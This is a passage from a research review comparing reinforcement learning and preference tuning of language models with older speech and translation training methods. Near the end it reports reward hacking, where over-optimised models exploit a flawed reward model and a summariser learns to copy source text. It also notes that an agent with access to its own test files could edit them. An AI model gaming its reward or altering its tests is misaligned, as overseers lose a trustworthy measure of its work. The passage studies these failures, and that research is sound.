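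Results from autumn 2026 support parts of both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterwards. With 64 samples per problem, the starting model solved all 29. Much of the early gain came from better formatting, but 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when marking ignored format. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports another crossover, in a 14-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a drop of one problem if the test had 30 problems.

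In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpening could produce the gains. They used power sampling, which needs no reward and samples answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. On a standard mathematics benchmark, this raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after reinforcement learning. On harder competition problems, it brought no consistent gain. The sampler left more of the long answers repetitive or unfinished, which may partly explain this result.

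They then generated each answer with the starting model, but used the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The table gives accuracy on 120 competition problems.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Starting model, first word forced to be "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Starting model with the trained model's tokens at 4% of positions | 18.4% | 43.3% |
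| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Most of the gain therefore depended on a few tokens that the starting model would not have produced by choosing its most probable tokens. Each borrowed token also affected all the text after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model had lost some useful variety.

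Most of these experiments used fairly small open models and short training runs, so their results do not set an upper limit on what longer training of larger models can achieve.

### Falling entropy

Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, as it did in machine translation. If it collapses, the model gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time. Group-based methods such as GRPO then stop learning, because they rely on differences in reward between those answers, and the rewards are equal.

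Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Changing the prompt may recover some of the variety. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) found that, with a fixed prompt, a prover trained by reinforcement learning wrote almost the same proof each time. The number of theorems it solved had a standard deviation of 1.5 between runs, which rose to 5.6 when the prompts varied.

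### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran essentially the same test as Choshen and colleagues, but on language models. A constant reward would produce no update in GRPO, so they rewarded answers by coin toss. These random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by 21.4 points on one benchmark, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

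Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping tilts the updates toward tokens that are already likely. The Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. When the team removed clipping, the gains were no longer reliable.

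Another explanation for the gains is that the model had seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen and attributed them to contaminated training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of each benchmark problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, but it describes the cause of the gains as unresolved.

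Memorised tests cannot explain all the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on arithmetic problems that they had generated themselves. They trained an earlier and a later pretraining checkpoint of OLMo-2 on identical answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. How much a model gains from random rewards therefore depends on what it has already learned.

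The gains varied greatly between runs, which the averages don't show. One run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point on average. A researcher who trained the model only once could have reported a very large gain or none.

### Why MERT gave different weights each time

Translation researchers had the same problem with MERT. Its error surface has many local optima, and the search often stops at one near its starting point. A common version started from 20 random points in each round, and another searched in random directions. Small differences could also grow, because the weights from one round determine which translations enter the pool for the next.

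Most researchers tuned each system once and compared the scores. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011) measured how risky this was in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* by tuning two Chinese–English systems 300 times each and two German–English systems 50 times each. In each pair, earlier research suggested that one system, labeled B, was better.

| | Chinese–English, A | Chinese–English, B | German–English, A | German–English, B |
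|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average test BLEU | 48.4 | 49.9 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Standard deviation between runs, tuning data | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation between runs, test data | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation from the choice of test sentences | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Scores varied more on the test data than on the tuning data, so two runs that looked equally good during tuning could differ on new text. If the German–English scores are normally distributed, comparing one run of each system would rank the worse system higher nearly 20% of the time. Averaging three runs of each would reduce that to about 6%.

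Ordinary significance tests do not detect this problem. Clark and colleagues used one that repeatedly swaps the two systems' translations of randomly chosen sentences and recalculates the difference in BLEU each time. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With one run per system, the test treats the tuned weights as fixed and accounts only for the choice of sentences. For the Chinese–English pair, the p-value was 0.0003 when they compared a low-scoring run of system A with a high-scoring run of system B, and 0.25 when they compared a high-scoring run of A with a low-scoring run of B. With five random runs of each system, it almost always fell between 0.001 and 0.034.

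They recommended tuning and testing every system at least three times, and more often when the expected effect is small. For judging translations by reading them, they recommended using the run with the median score. They also suspected that researchers trusted only gains above one BLEU point partly because they were aware that smaller gains often failed to replicate.

By this standard, Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gain of 0.35 BLEU on familiar data was small but probably not due to chance, because its standard deviation over three runs was 0.05.

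### Random seeds in language-model training

Language models have at least two sources of randomness, their training and the sampling of answers during a test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of sampling by testing nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. On AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, accuracy varied by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware could shift accuracy by up to 8 points.

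They then retested published models under uniform conditions. The table gives accuracy and standard deviation over ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
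| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting model) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. They did confirm DeepScaleR's gains. Oat-Zero improved greatly on MATH-500 and clearly on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which they read as a sign of overfitting to the older tests. They also found no general loss of variety in the models' answers after reinforcement learning, though they compared at most ten answers per problem.

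Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 open reasoning models whose published AIME scores were based on anywhere from 1 to 64 answers per problem. They recommend running small benchmarks with at least ten seeds and reporting the standard deviation alongside the average.

Testing one trained model many times does not show what a second training run would have produced, just as shuffling test sentences did not account for MERT's choice of weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training recipe with different seeds and found about twice as much variation between runs as the usual error bar suggests. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming tasks with three seeds and found modest variation, with standard deviations of about 0.5 points or less for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion.

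Preference tuning can add further variation, because a complete rerun of RLHF also trains a new reward model. Repeated runs would be especially useful when a study tries many settings and only one works. For example, the one WavLM setting that succeeded in the voice-extraction experiments by Peng and colleagues could have done so by chance.

Following Clark and colleagues' advice takes much more compute for a large language model than for a translation system with a dozen weights. One compromise is to repeat the training only on a smaller model. If smaller models generally vary more between runs, as they did on the programming tasks, this would tend to overestimate the noise in the large model, which is safer than underestimating it.

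## What language-model researchers inherited, what they found again, and where the comparison fails

Several years before InstructGPT, translation researchers were trying to learn from cheap human judgements. Rating a translation is much faster than writing one, and website visitors may do it for free. OpenAI's early papers on preference tuning cite some of this work, but not the research on MMI, MERT or PRO.

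### Translation systems that learned from ratings

In the usual set-up, the system translates a sentence once and receives a score for that translation, but no reference translation and no scores for other translations. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, simulated the user with a program that computed BLEU from references the learning algorithm never saw. Translations improved about as much as with methods that had more information. But people, unlike the program, don't always give the same translation the same score.

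Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, therefore added the flaws of human ratings to the simulation. They first used crowd workers' ratings of 7,200 translations to measure how much people vary. One person could easily give anything from 20 to 80 to a translation whose average rating was 50 out of 100. They then distorted sentence-level BLEU scores in three ways and trained two neural systems on the results. Training on undistorted scores raised sentence-level BLEU by 2.8 points for German–English and 1.1 for Chinese–English.

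| Distortion of the scores | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|
| Rounding to six or more levels | None |
| Rounding to 0 or 1 | Smaller, but still a gain |
| Random variation as large as that between people | About 30% smaller |
| Moderately harsh or generous scoring | At most about 10% smaller |
| Very harsh scoring (a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008) | Up to 35% smaller |

The simulated errors were independent, so they tended to cancel out over the roughly 165,000 sentences in each language pair, but errors that many raters share would not.

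Ratings from real users were harder to learn from than simulated scores. For *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues collected about 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 product titles on eBay. The users' average ratings did not correlate with experts' ratings (−0.05). The experts tended to agree with high ratings and disagree with low ones, and nobody could tell whether a low rating meant clumsy wording or a wrong meaning. Training on the ratings failed, probably because they were unreliable, since similar methods had worked with simulated scores on the same kind of text.

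*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested whether people judge translations more reliably by rating them or by comparing them. Sixteen students rated 800 German–English translations on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and used it to adapt a translation system to recorded talks. In the table, agreement is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

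| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | — |
| Raters' agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Strength of the reward model's correlation with an edit-based metric | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

This study is weaker evidence for ratings over comparisons than its abstract suggests. Ratings were more reliable than comparisons only after the adjustment, and the only statistically significant difference in agreement between raters was between adjusted and unadjusted ratings. The reward models differed more clearly, and the one trained on ratings was better.

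The amount of feedback mattered more than its noise. Reward models trained on BLEU scores of the same 800 translations raised the system to 28.2 BLEU, barely more than reward models trained on human ratings did, whereas unlimited scores computed from references raised it to 32.5. To supplement the 800 ratings, the reward models also trained on about 90,000 translations from other text, with BLEU scores in place of human ratings.

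### What the reference lists show

Four papers set the pattern for preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to story continuations and summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) improved the summaries with larger models and more careful labelling. The other two are the InstructGPT and DPO papers. The table lists the earlier research that each paper cites on training translation systems, and any that it cites on speech recognition.

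| Paper | Translation | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | MIXER, Google's 2016 system, Nguyen and colleagues, the ratings study by Kreutzer and colleagues | One paper on choosing which recordings to label |
| Stiennon and colleagues | MIXER, Google's 2016 system, Nguyen and colleagues, the eBay study, an actor-critic method | A 1977 report, for beam search |
| Ouyang and colleagues | The eBay study, the actor-critic method | None |
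| Rafailov and colleagues | MIXER, the ratings study by Kreutzer and colleagues | None |

None of the four papers cites MMI, MPE, MERT, PRO or minimum risk training. Stiennon and colleagues do cite Och, who introduced MERT, but for a paper on the summarisation metric ROUGE.

For translation, the evidence of influence goes beyond citations. Ouyang and colleagues write that work on human feedback in translation, among other fields, influenced the earlier summarisation research. Ryan Lowe, who worked on both the 2020 summarisation paper and InstructGPT, had also co-written *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (2016) with Bahdanau, Brakel and others. OpenAI's papers list the 2016 paper as work on human feedback, which is inaccurate because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the method had access to reference translations during training.

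The connection to the older tuning methods is less direct. Riezler, who co-wrote the bandit and rating studies, had earlier worked with Simianer and Dyer on discriminative training for statistical translation. *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016), by Sokolov and others, cites that work, and Kreutzer and colleagues describe their objective as similar to minimum risk training. This shows that the research communities were in contact, but not that anyone at OpenAI borrowed an idea from MERT or minimum risk training.

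Machine translation researchers also borrowed from work on preference learning. Kreutzer and colleagues took their pairwise reward model from a 2017 paper by Christiano and others on learning from human preferences in simulated environments. Ziegler and colleagues took their method of collecting comparisons from the same paper.

The next table sorts the main ideas by the evidence for their origin. "Found again" means the papers credit another source or none. Researchers may still have known the older work without citing it.

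| Idea | Older counterpart | Status in preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a score for the whole output | MIXER | Inherited: three of the four papers cite it |
| Human judgement as the score | Ratings of translations | Inherited in part: the InstructGPT paper states the influence |
| Logistic loss on pairs | PRO | Probably a common ancestor |
| KL penalty towards the starting model | Speaker adaptation in 2013 | Found again: the credit goes to control theory |
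| Retraining on a growing pool of outputs | MERT | Found again |
| Training from several random starts and keeping the best | MERT's restarts | Found again: the credit goes to research on fine-tuning |
| Smoothing that depends on the data for each parameter | I-smoothing | Not taken up |
| Compact graphs of competing outputs | Lattices | Not taken up |
| Ratings on a scale | Five-point translation ratings | Tried in 2019 and dropped |

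PRO and DPO share a loss, but DPO's probably did not come from PRO. Stiennon and colleagues credit their reward model to learning to rank, a field that trained search engines to order their results. Hopkins and May called their paper on PRO *Tuning as Ranking*, which points to the same field.

The KL penalty has a clearer history. Ziegler and colleagues followed *Sequence Tutor* (2016), in which Jaques, Gu and others start with a model trained by likelihood, then train it to maximise a reward while staying close to the original model. The paper presents this method as a form of KL control, which comes from control theory.

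The growing pool reappeared in preference tuning for practical reasons. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously while the model trained. The software was hard to debug, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. They recommended working in batches instead, in a loop very close to MERT's: collect comparisons, train the reward model, tune the language model, then collect more comparisons from the tuned model. Each new reward model could train on all the comparisons collected so far.

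Ziegler and colleagues also tried ratings from 1 to 10 before settling on comparisons. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, scores drifted as the model improved, and someone who always answered 7 or 8 could pass the quality checks. Kreutzer and colleagues had also found that raters used the scale differently, but they could correct for it because they had a small, fixed set of translations. Ziegler and colleagues were labelling tens of thousands of outputs from a changing model, so the two teams' conclusions do not really conflict.

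### Preference methods return to speech and translation

Stiennon and colleagues suggested that their methods could be used for machine translation and speech synthesis. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tuned a translation model on preference pairs in 2024, and Peng and colleagues used DPO in 2026 to train a model that isolates one speaker's voice. Both groups used automatic metrics to choose the preferred outputs, so their methods closely resemble the earlier PRO.

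Speech recognition would also return to an old objective if developers trained recognisers with GRPO, a group-based reinforcement learning method, using negative word error rate as the reward. Apart from GRPO's rescaling and clipping, this is minimum risk training.

It would also have the weakness Tian and colleagues found, because it needs a recogniser that still makes mistakes on its training recordings. If a recogniser transcribes a recording perfectly 99% of the time, eight samples will all be perfect 92% of the time, and GRPO then has no difference between samples to learn from.

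### Wrong transcripts and noisy preferences

Both fields train on labels that are sometimes wrong. Like MMI, the logistic loss used for reward models and DPO gives the most weight to examples whose labels have low probability under the model, including mislabelled ones.

The size of the problem depends on how often people choose the wrong answer. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers who compared the same summaries agreed 72% of the time. If every comparison is equally hard and people make mistakes independently, each person is right about 83% of the time, because 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. A majority of three people should then agree with a fourth about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% agreement between such majorities and their own researchers, so at least part of the disagreement looks like random error.

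Now suppose that 17% of labels are wrong and the model leads by a margin of 3 in the direction most labels favour. The push on each correctly labelled pair is 5% of its maximum, while the push on each mislabelled pair is 95%. The mislabelled pairs then supply about four-fifths of the total push, and they drive the margin down until the two sides balance at about 1.6. Random mistakes therefore shrink the margin but do not reverse it, as long as the model can't memorise which pairs are mislabelled.

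Speech researchers often removed suspect data, as Veselý and colleagues did when they ignored frames whose lattices lacked the reference. Filtering worked less well for preferences. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still worth keeping, and that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not help. This makes sense if most doubtful labels are still right more often than not. A label with a 65% chance of being right contains about a fifth as much information as one with an 83% chance, whereas a transcript of the wrong recording contains no useful information about the words.

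Averaging does not help with mistakes that labellers share. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy, and 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries came straight from the source text. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy. The preference results already used a majority of three labellers, and adding more labellers with the same habit would not have exposed the problem.

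Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Both summarisation papers report agreement rates, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) goes too far in objecting that OpenAI's work had not evaluated the reliability of its preferences. But neither paper reports a controlled comparison of preferences with ratings like the one Kreutzer and colleagues made.

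### Disagreement without error

When two transcribers write down different words, at least one has usually made a mistake, but two people who prefer different answers may both be right. Ouyang and colleagues say that no system can match everyone's preferences and that following the average labeller may be undesirable. Most of their comparisons had only one labeller, which made it hard to tell carelessness from a difference in taste.

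RLHF can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that only a modest majority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers, 40% prefer detailed ones, and the starting model gives both kinds equally often. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly scores short answers higher by log(0.6/0.4). In the optimal RLHF model, the odds of a short answer are then 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β = 1, the model gives short answers 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer them. With β = 0.1, it gives them 98% of the time.

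A recogniser should behave this way. If the evidence slightly favours "phone" over "foam", it should output "phone" every time, because only one of the words was spoken. Sharpening is therefore mostly harmless in speech recognition, but that lesson applies only weakly to preference tuning, where sharpening can remove answers that many people want.

### A score that has to be learned

Speech researchers could stop training when the word error rate on new recordings began to rise. A reward model's score gives no such warning.

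Stiennon and colleagues trained models with different KL penalties against an early reward model and asked people to judge the summaries. As optimisation increased, quality rose and then fell, the same pattern that the 2022 scaling study later measured with a "gold" reward model. In the most heavily optimised models, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

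The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Early stopping, the usual remedy in speech recognition, therefore needs fresh human judgements as well as new prompts. Translation systems tuned to learned metrics such as BLEURT are a better precedent here than speech recognisers tuned to word error rate.

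### From a dozen weights to billions

In their standard translation systems, Hopkins and May had up to about 100 tuning sentences per weight. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on about 65,000 comparisons, or roughly 100,000 parameters per comparison.

Stiennon and colleagues' reward models became more accurate as they grew, whereas by the standards of older discriminative training they should have overfitted badly. Each doubling of model size raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.8%, compared with 1.1% for each doubling of the data. When Woodland and Povey trained on 18 hours of speech, by contrast, MMI helped their larger model less than their smaller one. Pretraining probably explains the difference, because a larger language model has already learned more about text before it is trained on comparisons. The old advice to keep the model small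 when data are scarce is therefore a poor guide to preference tuning.

The lesson about chance results applies whatever the number of weights. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the best one, much as MERT users restarted their search. Ziegler and colleagues could not do many repeated runs with human labellers. Their model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons on Reddit posts, and they attributed such odd results partly to noise.

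### Outputs that change what happens next

A recogniser's transcript does not affect the recording, which is one reason researchers could reuse the same lattices for several rounds of training. A language model that works as an agent partly determines its own later inputs. If it sends a different query to a search engine, it gets different documents, and a stored record of the old search does not show what would have happened after the new query. The evidence from speech recognition that old competing transcripts remain useful is therefore much weaker for agents than for models that write a single answer.

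An agent with access to the files that test its program might also be able to change the tests. A speech recogniser cannot edit the reference transcript, which is part of why word error rate was safe. Developers of agents have to create that separation between the system and its scoring themselves.

A language model can fail in worse ways than a recogniser, even when it only produces text. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. With both reversed, the model kept writing fluent text while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished. They suggested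 giving every labeller a way to stop the run, like the cord that lets workers halt a Toyota production line.
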